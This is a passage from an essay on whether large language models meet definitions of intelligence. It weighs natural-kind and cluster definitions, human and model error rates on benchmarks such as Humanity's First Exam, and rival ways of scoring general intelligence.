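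Finally, it can be reasonable to add a condition after machines have met the old ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recalls the argument, familiar from Descartes, that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli but could never arrange them to suit the endless variety of situations that people deal with. For centuries, that ability separated people from machines well enough. Now that models write fluently, the paper warns of "linguistic pareidolia", which is seeing a humanlike mind in text because it resembles what thinking people produce. As with Maudlin's fruit, closer checks make sense once good imitations are common, but they have to test for the right thing. A bank worried about machines that forge signatures could ask everyone for proof that they are alive, which would catch the machines but wouldn't show whether the payment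 was genuine.

Requiring intelligent things to be alive therefore looks arbitrary on its own, but requiring self-awareness or goals of their own might not be. Critics who propose such a condition should say what it helps to explain, and those who call language models intelligent should explain the same thing without it.

### How a category that starts from humans can grow

Some philosophers would say that this puts the definition before the examples. On a view influenced by Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, we learn what thinking and deciding are from other people's behaviour, and apply these words to anything else by extension or analogy. Humans are then in the category because it began with them, not because they met a criterion, and the remaining question is how the category extends to other things.

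#### By shared inner nature

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of how this works for a word like "gold". Speakers use "gold" for whatever has the same inner nature as certain samples, even before anyone knows what that nature is. Chemists found that gold atoms have 79 protons, so pyrite was never gold, even when everyone took it for gold. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) rejects this account for the mind and prefers an older tradition that treats a kind as something like a junction in a network of causes.

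If "intelligence" worked like "gold", with humans as the samples, it would apply to anything that shared the inner structure that explains human thought. Current models would probably not qualify. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) says that even the best models implement their abilities in significantly different ways from brains, and that they are easily disrupted by small changes that don't bother people. It is less clear which structure matters. A model isn't made of cells, but it and a person could both use a general procedure for adding, and requiring more similarity than that may be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

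Being artificial does not by itself exclude something from a natural kind. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, points out that a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond. "Natural" in "natural kind" means "not arbitrary". But Boyle thinks that kinds with an inner essence, like gold, are rare in the study of life and probably of minds. Some biological kinds are historical instead. A bat's wing and a human arm are both vertebrate forelimbs because they descend from the same ancestral limb. If human intelligence were a historical kind, no machine or extraterrestrial could belong to it, whatever its abilities.

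#### By function

A mechanical pump can serve as an artificial heart because it does what a heart does. If intelligence is also a matter of function, anything that does the same job is intelligent, and the definition has to specify what that job is. If answers were the only test, a look-up table of stored answers would count as intelligent.

Carson Johnston's definition for Western University, under which a system with one flexible function has some intelligence, raises another difficulty. Johnston infers that a system is more intelligent the more functions it can perform, and that Turing-completeness, the ability to compute anything that can be computed, could be a sign of maximum intelligence. But an old laptop with unlimited memory would be Turing-complete, and so would a clerk with unlimited paper and the right instructions. By this measure, the laptop would be as intelligent as any possible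 machine, even with no useful programs installed. Johnston's requirement that a system interact flexibly with its environment avoids some of this problem, and Johnston admits that the definition may so far be too undemanding to be useful.

#### By a cluster of features

Wittgenstein denied that all the things we call by one name must have something in common. In a passage of the *Brown Book* on the Wittgenstein Project's site, he asks what is similar about searching your memory for a word and searching a park for a friend. He suggests that one kind of answer is to describe a series of cases in between. We could do the same for intelligence, starting with a mathematician who works alone, then one who consults a colleague, then one who consults a model, and finally a model that needs only the question. No step is very large. But a similar series could lead from a mathematician to a pencil,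 so a series of cases doesn't tell us where to stop applying the word.

A cluster definition can provide a stopping point by requiring most of the features on a list but no particular one. For example, it could require any seven of Højer and colleagues' ten criteria. This kind of definition largely avoids step 3. Someone who is paralysed or can't plan may lack one or two features and still meet the threshold. This doesn't show that the missing features are irrelevant, because each one counts towards the total. A model that lacked four features would fall short, even if for each of those four there were an intelligent person who lacked it.

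The number seven is arbitrary, though, and any list would be too. Boyle describes a better kind of cluster, in which something explains why the features occur together. Chickenpox brings spots, fever and loss of appetite because a single virus causes them all. If we knew what makes planning, reasoning and adaptability occur together in people, we could ask whether a model has the same thing, or something like it. A model that showed some of the features for unrelated reasons would be like a patient whose spots came from an allergy instead of the virus.

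#### As an investigative kind

Boyle proposes treating a human capacity as an investigative kind, a group of things that we presume belong together because of something we haven't yet identified. Researchers begin with familiar cases and look for what unites them. In Boyle's example, people noticed large white bears in the Arctic and assumed that they formed a kind. Geneticists then grouped them by ancestry and interbreeding, and ecologists by their place in the ecosystem. The bears of Alaska's ABC islands are brown and live like brown bears but can have fertile offspring with polar bears, so they count as polar bears under the genetic grouping but not under the ecological one.

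Boyle insists that whatever kind researchers find when they study a human capacity must include the human cases, or the researchers would have changed the subject. This agrees with step 2 of the parity argument. But the human cases don't fix the kind's boundary, so they can't establish step 4. Millière and Rathkopf recommend the same approach to language models, using human abilities as a template for the search and not as necessary conditions.

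The approach also explains why these arguments so often stall. Rats will free a trapped companion, and some researchers concluded that rats have something like empathy. Sceptics replied that this conclusion requires showing that the rats act only when the companion is distressed and would walk away if their presence made things worse. An optimist can answer that people sometimes hug a distressed friend who hates being touched, and we still call that empathy. This answer is step 3 again, and it counts against the sceptics' requirement. But it doesn't show that the rats have empathy, because we still don't know what connects the human cases to one another or to the rats.

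Sometimes the search changes our minds about humans. Psychologists have long looked for insight in animals, meaning the sudden solution of a problem after being stuck. Critics explained the animals' successes by ordinary learning, and it then turned out that people's successes could be explained similarly. Some researchers now suspect that the "aha!" moment is only a feeling that accompanies many different ways of solving problems. Boyle says we could respond by denying that insight exists, splitting it into several things, or keeping the word and changing our idea of what it means. The same could happen to general intelligence. A long enough search might show that a typical adult's abilities don't form one kind, and then Gopnik would be right to reject step 1.

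Boyle's approach resembles choosing a definition for a purpose, but our interests have a smaller role: they determine whether we study brain disease or the evolution of minds, and the facts then determine which grouping gives the best predictions in that field. Antirealists dispute this role for the facts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they accept that some categories are more useful than others but deny that this is because those categories match kinds in the world. They could still ask whether grouping models with people is useful.

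Grouping language models with people is at present useful for some abilities and not for others. If a model has learned a general method of adding, what we know about addition helps us predict its answers, just as it would for a person. But, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned, we can infer less about other abilities from a model's law exam result than from a person's. If intelligence is supposed to let us predict other abilities from one, then language models don't yet belong to the same kind as people, though many of their separate abilities might.

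### Seven definitions and six candidates

The crow is a useful test because it can do much less than a typical adult human but is clearly not a machine. Pothos and Widdows cite reports that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. The table applies seven definitions to the crow and five other candidates, though some entries are debatable.

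| Definition of intelligence | Typical adult | Infant | Crow | Calculator | Look-up table | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can do every computable task | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gives answers that show breadth and depth | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Is a living thing that solves problems | Yes | Yes, simple ones | Yes | No | No | No |
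| Belongs to a kind that normally reasons | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Unclear what is normal for it |
| Performs some function flexibly and adaptively | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Shares the inner nature of human thought | Yes | Largely | Partly | No | No | Not in its materials; otherwise unknown |
| Has most of the ten features in the survey | Yes | Borderline | Probably | No | No | Disputed |

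The definition in the first row excludes typical adults, so the parity argument correctly rules it out. The other six all include typical adults but differ on whether the language model is intelligent, and the argument gives us no way to choose among them.

The infant and the crow illustrate the argument from marginal cases. Only the definition based on belonging to a reasoning kind clearly includes infants without clearly including crows, and an infant meets it without doing anything.

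The crow can't discuss law or do algebra, so it fails on breadth and depth, where the language model does best. But unlike the model, it easily qualifies as a living thing that solves problems. Two people who disagree about which is more intelligent may agree about everything the crow and the model can do, and differ over whether finding food matters more than passing the bar exam.

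## Whether mistakes disqualify

A definition of intelligence can list abilities such as reasoning and counting, but it also needs a standard for how well something must reason or count. Nobody counts correctly every time, so a definition that includes typical adults must allow some mistakes. Under the parity argument, the same allowance applies to language models. How large it should be depends on how many mistakes people make, which we tend to underestimate.

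### An inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" to name the bias of treating human behaviour as the standard for an ability while exaggerating how well humans do. Buckner traces the exaggeration to introspection and cultural tradition. We feel that we think rationally and know our own motives, but a good deal of psychological research casts doubt on both.

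One of Buckner's examples comes from research on chimpanzees. Some experimenters tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and sceptics then compared the two. We can easily overlook the unequal conditions if we assume that a child's reasoning is too good to depend on whose lap the child sits on.

Something similar can happen when a test for machines has no human score, because readers may assume that people would get full marks. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 117 people answered questions from nine AI tests on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. Each question had one official answer, and on average people agreed with it only 69.7% of the time. On a test that asked whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time,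 less than the 50% expected from guessing. Ying and colleagues doubt some of the official answers. For example, the answer key classed "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, while participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. Whether or not the official answers are right, a model that scored 80% on these tests would match them more often than the participants did.

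Buckner defends neural networks against the common criticisms that they need too much data, that odd images fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit loopholes in a task instead of solving it. The criticism about images is the most relevant here. In a well-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers altered the pixels too slightly for people to see any difference, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Other researchers have made "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks confidently label as objects. Critics concluded that the networks had never really learned what pandas or other things look like.

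Buckner's first reply is about the test. Zhou and Firestone showed people rubbish images with a list of possible labels and asked them to guess which label a network had chosen. People guessed well. The network had to pick a label from its list, whereas a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone thinking that it is a picture of a duck. Buckner suggests that the networks judged the resemblance correctly but had no way to distinguish looking like something from being a picture of it. Nobody had trained them to make this distinction, which young children and adult chimpanzees also find difficult.

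The second reply is that the networks may be using real clues that we can't see. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images, and these networks then did well on new, ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed from the training images the features that made networks easy to fool, the networks did worse on ordinary photographs. The features therefore carry information about what is in a picture. Buckner says that our failure to use them may reflect a limit of our eyes or minds, and that we shouldn't count it against a network that it detects more than we do.

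This argument works better for the rubbish images than for the panda. A rubbish image has no right label, but the altered photograph still shows a panda, so "gibbon" is wrong even if the clue is usually reliable. Buckner does not deny that such images are a security risk, but the mistake no longer shows that the network can't recognise animals. Visual illusions fool people in a similar way, and we don't conclude that people can't see.

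### Failures caused by the test

Buckner doesn't discuss language, but Millière and Rathkopf make a related point about language models. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is missing. We don't make this assumption about people, for example when a tired accountant adds a column wrong. They say researchers often warn that a language model's success may not show real ability, but rarely that its failure may not show a lack of it.

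Sometimes a test requires a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether language models could tell that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". They numbered the sentences and asked some models for the number of the better one. They also checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The second method, which didn't require the models to answer a question, often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar, and people often follow the grammar of their native language without being able to explain it.

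A model may also make mistakes because it can't do enough computation before it answers. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user allows before answering. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", which makes no sense, and after more it preferred "glow sticks". A third cause is that processes inside the network can interfere with each other, as memorised answers did with a general method in the addition networks.

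Without some restriction, this idea could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand lower the score and be separate from the ability being tested. Speed is part of sprinting ability, for example, so a sprinter can't object that a race tests speed. It is often harder to say what belongs to a thinking ability, as two disputes from the early 2020s show.

### Nested sentences

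In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man". The second pair is nested inside the first. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier finding that only two of the 1,300 units in an English language model of an older type tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. The researchers predicted that a network with so few such units would handle agreement between the outer noun and verb in a nested sentence, but not between the inner pair if they were also some distance apart. They confirmed this in an Italian model, then asked Italian speakers to spot agreement errors in similar sentences. People also had more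 trouble with the inner pair, but they stayed above chance, while the network fell below it.

The language models behind today's chatbots use a newer design, the transformer. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. They checked whether each model gave the right verb form ("holds") a higher probability than the wrong one ("hold"), so random guessing would succeed half the time. With short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. They then added three words, such as "near the cabinets". When "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural, every model chose the wrong verb more often than the right one. The researchers conclude that transformers share the older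 networks' weakness with nested structure.

But the human participants had received instructions, examples and feedback, whereas the models had received none. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how Lampinen re-examined the comparison by giving a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each question. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that, even after their training, people seemed to perform close to chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

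Lampinen changed both the model and the instructions, but the examples in the instructions seem to have made a difference. Millière notes that GPT-3, which was much larger than GPT-2, had also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition, so Chinchilla probably didn't do better only because it was larger. It also seems reasonable to count the examples as removing an extra demand, because a handful of sentences could show a model what sort of sentence to expect but could hardly teach it English grammar.

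### Letter strings

The other dispute is about analogies. If ABC becomes ABE, for example, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including this one.

Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 by testing models on problems with scrambled alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins T, K, B, R, M, Q. If TKB becomes TKM, then KBR should become KBQ, because the last letter again moves forward two places. The rule is the same as before, but knowing the usual order of the letters no longer helps. The models did worse on these problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

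According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled problems require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models of the time did badly unless they could run a computer program. On this account, the models failed at counting, not analogy. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like.

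Webb's explanation is plausible, but the extra demand is less clearly separate from the ability here. Someone who understands an analogy only when the letters are in the usual order has a limited grasp of it. A good test would be to give the model the position of each letter. If it then found the answer, counting would be the problem, but if it still failed, Lewis and Mitchell would have the better explanation.

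Neither dispute tells us much about the models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* has no category for nested sentences, and its analogy questions failed the quality checks. It does include tasks that need similar bookkeeping, such as reversing a string of letters or following rules for symbols while ignoring their usual meanings. The 18 models averaged 98% on a single try at the original questions in the category containing these tasks. The failures of the early 2020s therefore probably did not reflect a permanent limit on systems that learn by predicting text.

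### The kind of mistake

A critic can accept all this and still say that models make the wrong kind of mistake. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who worked with Lewis on the scrambled alphabets, argues this in The Yale Review. People make mistakes too, but she writes that models go wrong "in bizarre and unpredictable ways". A system that beats people at advanced mathematics may fail a problem for schoolchildren.

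In one of Mitchell's examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this one. Newer models may well do better, but this kind of mistake bothers Mitchell because we would be surprised if someone who could do university mathematics subtracted the small kiwis.

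The kind of mistake matters partly because it affects what we can predict. Mitchell, like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, thinks we can infer less about a model's other skills from one skill than we could about a person's.

Mistakes can also reveal how a system gets its right answers. A child who says that 7 × 8 is 54 has probably misremembered the multiplication table, but a child who says "Tuesday" may not have understood the question. Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions, and its high score concealed this. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions another of Mitchell's warnings, about Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse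 was responding to unintended cues from the people watching, which was clear from its failure when nobody present knew the answer.

Pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't defend the parity argument against Mitchell's objection, because typical adults who can do advanced mathematics don't usually fail at simple sums. A definition of intelligence could include typical adults and still rule out that combination, but we would need a reason to rule it out. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which do as well as people, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors and doubts. A strange mistake is good evidence that a system isn't human-like. It counts against intelligence only if it shows that the system's abilities are narrower than they seemed, like those of the network that looked for rulers. According to Quanta Magazine, Mitchell's own name for AI is "alien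 intelligence", which suggests something intelligent but unlike us.

### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by a team at Google, measures how often models fail at things people find simple. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The team ran every question six times on each model and used the results to estimate how often the model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers.

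| | Single try | All sixteen answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| People, on original questions only | 90.8% | Not measured |

The five best models score between 96% and 98% on a single try, but their average falls to 85.8% when all sixteen answers must be right. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions a model gets wrong on every run, and half from questions it sometimes gets right.

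The team concluded that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they get at least one right answer in almost every group. That is weak evidence, because one correct answer in sixteen could be a lucky guess about the number of mugs. Stronger evidence is that when one of the twelve best models makes a mistake in a group, it usually gets only one of the four questions wrong and answers the other three correctly on every run. A model that couldn't count at all would not do this, so something about the particular question seems to disrupt an ability the model has.

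Visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. Many of these are close, such as counts that are off by one, and some involve objects that partly hide each other. This makes it harder to treat the results as a measure of intelligence. A mathematician with poor eyesight might also miscount the mugs, and that wouldn't count against their mathematical ability. When the team let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its sixteen-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The large gain clearly illustrates Millière and Rathkopf's point about room to compute. The small gain on visual tasks suggests that the model has trouble seeing.

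A smaller group of mistakes looks more like a failure to think. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle, though an important detail was different. People do this too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah.

#### The human score

Four people answered each original question, without calculators or other tools. Their accuracy on the 136 originals in the final exam was 90.8%, lower than that of the five best models. This is surprising, because the team had chosen the questions in a way that favoured people. They kept an original only if at least three of the four people got it right and at least one of a panel of models got it wrong. Before the team removed the questions that people found hard, human accuracy was 80.3%. Most of the 18 models came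 out later, so the team did not select questions to defeat those particular models.

People and models also did badly on different tasks. On the larger set of original questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, and best on visual ones, at 84%, while models showed the opposite pattern. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. So whether a set of mistakes looks bizarre depends partly on who chooses the questions, since an exam made up of deductions that people get wrong and models get right would make human intelligence look uneven too.

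The team did not ask anyone to answer the same question four times or to try the variants. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get sixteen in a row only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because some are more careful than others and most errors would fall on the same few questions. But nobody knows how much better, so we can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent than the best models.

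### Invented answers and false memories

Mitchell also complains in The Yale Review that a model which summarises real books accurately may summarise a nonexistent book just as confidently. People usually call such answers hallucinations. Some compare them to human false memories, while others find the comparison misleading.

People make similar mistakes. If they hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. They aren't lying, and "sleep" is a word the list might have contained. A language model's invented book summary similarly contains the sort of plot that a book with that title might have. People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, and Buckner cites evidence that we have much less access to its causes than we think. Even in *Humanity's First Exam*, three of the four people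 who answered a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

But most false memories distort or add to something that happened. A typical adult who hears an unfamiliar book title will say they haven't read it. If they gave a detailed summary instead, we would suspect they were bluffing or unwell. Some patients with brain damage sincerely invent such answers, which doctors call confabulation. These patients don't show that typical adults can't notice when they know nothing about a book, just as newborns don't show that typical adults can't learn a card game.

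The way we question models may explain part of the difference. Students guess more in an exam that gives no marks for "I don't know", and the image networks had to choose a label even when they had no good answer. If a model stopped inventing books once told it could admit ignorance, we should blame the original instructions. If it carried on, it would lack something that most adults have. Because humans have false memories, we can't require that an intelligent being never sincerely say anything false, but we can still require that it usually notice when it has no basis for an answer.

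### Which demands people meet

The requirement that an intelligent being make no mistakes is the easiest to reject, because people would fail it. People got about one in five of the exam's candidate questions wrong, although its writers had tried to make them easy. One question asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four people left out or added a letter.

People also fail to master whole fields, including the one they practise most, their native language. Millière describes an English grammar test that involves picking the better of two sentences. Individual people agreed with the official answers an estimated 88.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the answer key, as in Ying's study, but in Lampinen's reanalysis native speakers struggled with nested sentences even after practice. If adults haven't completely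 mastered their own language, we can't require a model to master law or medicine before we call it intelligent.

Consistency on easy questions is different, because people seem to meet this demand most of the time. We would be surprised if a colleague who could count four mugs on Monday couldn't do it on Tuesday. All four people correctly answered 86 of the exam's 136 original questions. At least three correctly answered each of the rest, but the way the questions were selected guaranteed this. These figures measure agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, so everyday experience is still the main evidence. A definition can reasonably require consistency on easy questions, but only as much as people show. The best models already beat people on a single try, so it would be risky to assume that they are less consistent than people, at least on questions without pictures.

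The evidence on whether people know when they may be wrong is mixed. In Loru and colleagues' experiment on news sources, people showed more doubt than the models did when the evidence was poor. But people are often overconfident, and the three who named a treaty presumably thought they were right. Typical adults seem to have a useful but unreliable sense of their own ignorance.

Newer models seem to differ in how often they hedge when they are wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, an AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers it examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Models refused to commit to any answer in only 4% of wrong answers. These figures don't show which models can detect when they may be wrong, because the team did not check how often the models hedged when they were right. A model that hedged in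 39% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones would be quite good at detecting its mistakes, but if it hedged in 39% of its right answers too, it would show no such ability. To compare models with people, researchers could give both the same easy questions several times, in several versions, and ask each time how sure they were.

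## Judging a system on all tasks at once

General intelligence covers many kinds of task, so anyone judging whether a system has it must choose which tasks count and how to combine the results. Two people can accept all of a language model's scores and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they chose differently.

### Passing every task

The strictest rule requires success at every task on the list. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks, and the tasks are independent. Their chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 1,000 tasks it is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so we wouldn't expect even one of the eight billion people alive to pass. In practice, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so more people would pass than these figures suggest. But a long list will also include tasks that most people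 can't do at all, such as translating Finnish or reading an X-ray, so few people, if any, would count as intelligent.

Some people want a rule like this anyway. In February 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI is Here*, argued that the newest models could reason, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The post admitted that they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, and called them "minimum viable AGI". One commenter objected that "AGI can't have exceptions", because the term exists to contrast with narrow AI, which matches humans at some things but not others. The commenter considered a system narrow, however useful, if it couldn't do something that a typical person can do on a computer.

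To make this testable, the commenter suggested that an AGI must beat half of the human participants at every task anyone can define. No human could do that. Someone with an even chance of finishing in the top half at each of 100 independent tasks has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of doing so at all of them. The "typical human" in this test is a composite who matches the middle performer at each task. The commenter might not mind, since the proposal is about machines, but a machine that fails the test could still be intelligent by the standards we apply to people.

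Other users replied that people use "AGI" in many different ways, so nobody can rightly call the looser uses wrong. One added that even a crisp definition would become vague in practice, because people would call a system AGI for most purposes even though it failed at a few things that seemed unimportant. Another borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's image of hikers who climb into a cloud and can't say exactly when they entered it, but who should rope themselves together at some stage. A third said that we can ask which direction a house is in when we are across the city and can treat it as a point, but not when we are standing in its yard.

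These replies explain why the boundary is vague, but they don't show that today's models are inside it. The weaker part of the objection is its assumption that "general" means "without exception". A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner refers some patients to specialists. But the commenter is right that the word would be meaningless if it allowed any number of exceptions, because a shop that sells only nails and paint isn't a general store. So we need a rule for how many exceptions to allow and how bad they can be.

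### Minimum, average and pass mark

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for a person and a language model.

| | Person | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 50 | 98 |
| General knowledge | 60 | 97 |
| Writing | 65 | 95 |
| Counting objects in photographs | 95 | 75 |
| Remembering last week's conversations | 80 | 10 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |
| Average score | 70 | 75 |
| Number of scores of 60 or more | 4 | 4 |

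The person wins if we compare their lowest scores, the model wins if we compare their average scores, and they tie if we count the tasks each passed with a score of at least 60.

The parity argument requires a definition of intelligence that includes the person. If the definition sets a minimum average score, that minimum can be at most 70, the person's average, and the model meets it because it averages 75. If the definition instead sets a minimum score on every task, that minimum can be at most 50, the person's lowest score, but it could be 40, which would include the person and exclude the model. So step 4 holds under the first rule but may fail under the second, and we can't determine which rule to use from the fact that humans are intelligent.

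Changing the list can reverse the result. Suppose we replace the memory task with translating Finnish, at which the person scores 5 and the model 95. The person's lowest score falls to 5 and their average to 55, while the model's lowest score rises to 75 and its average to 92. The person now passes only three tasks and the model passes all five. The model can meet any demand that the person can, whichever rule we use. A critic could reply that most adults remember last week's conversations and few know Finnish, so memory belongs on the list and Finnish doesn't. Choosing tasks that most adults can do is reasonable, but it guarantees that people will do well.

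Each rule suits some purposes. An airline should judge pilots by their lowest score, because a pilot who takes off well but can't land is unfit to fly. A decathlon adds up points, so an athlete can win it despite a poor javelin throw. A pass mark allows a few failures, which makes it much easier to meet than a requirement to pass every task. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Someone with a 95% chance at each of ten independent tasks would pass at least eight about 99% of the time, but all ten only about 60% of the time.

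A definition that requires success at "most" tasks also sets a sort of pass mark. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses "AGI" for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. This standard is demanding because the AI is compared with different experts on each task. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends comparing AI with skilled people, arguing that we don't hire people at random. That makes sense for an employer, but a good accountant would fail the same test when compared with translators and radiologists at their own work.

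The scores must also all come from one system. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, but did not define the term. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution within days, but AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had found the solution, while Astra helped to formalise and check it. An assessment of Astra should therefore count that help but not the discovery.

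### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of results from human mental tests. The paper groups these abilities into ten areas, each worth ten points.

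| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
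| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A total of 100 signifies AGI. The total measures progress as an average, but an average reaches its maximum only when every part does, so a system must do something close to passing every task to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which is more than having a degree. Using their definition in the parity argument is a problem because it would exclude many people whom everyone considers intelligent. A deaf historian, for example, would lose most of the points for auditory processing.

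The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. If we combined the two kinds of long-term memory and averaged nine areas instead of ten, GPT-5 would score 61. If storing new memories counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 32. The paper warns that a system with a total of 90 and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025) makes a similar complaint in *From Checklists to Clusters* about a system that earns nine points for speed although it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

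Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He tries other ways of combining the same ten scores, including the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product. It equals the ordinary average when all the scores are the same, and falls further below it as they become more uneven. By his count, GPT-5's ordinary average is 58 (one point more than in the original paper), its geometric mean is 16, and its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, is 0. He prefers a measure that blends a range of rules from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, on which GPT-5 scores 24.

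The 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive constant. A constant a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would have roughly doubled the result. Fourati defends the blended score by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But that comparison depends on the benchmark, since GPT-5 would have scored well above 58% on a mathematics test.

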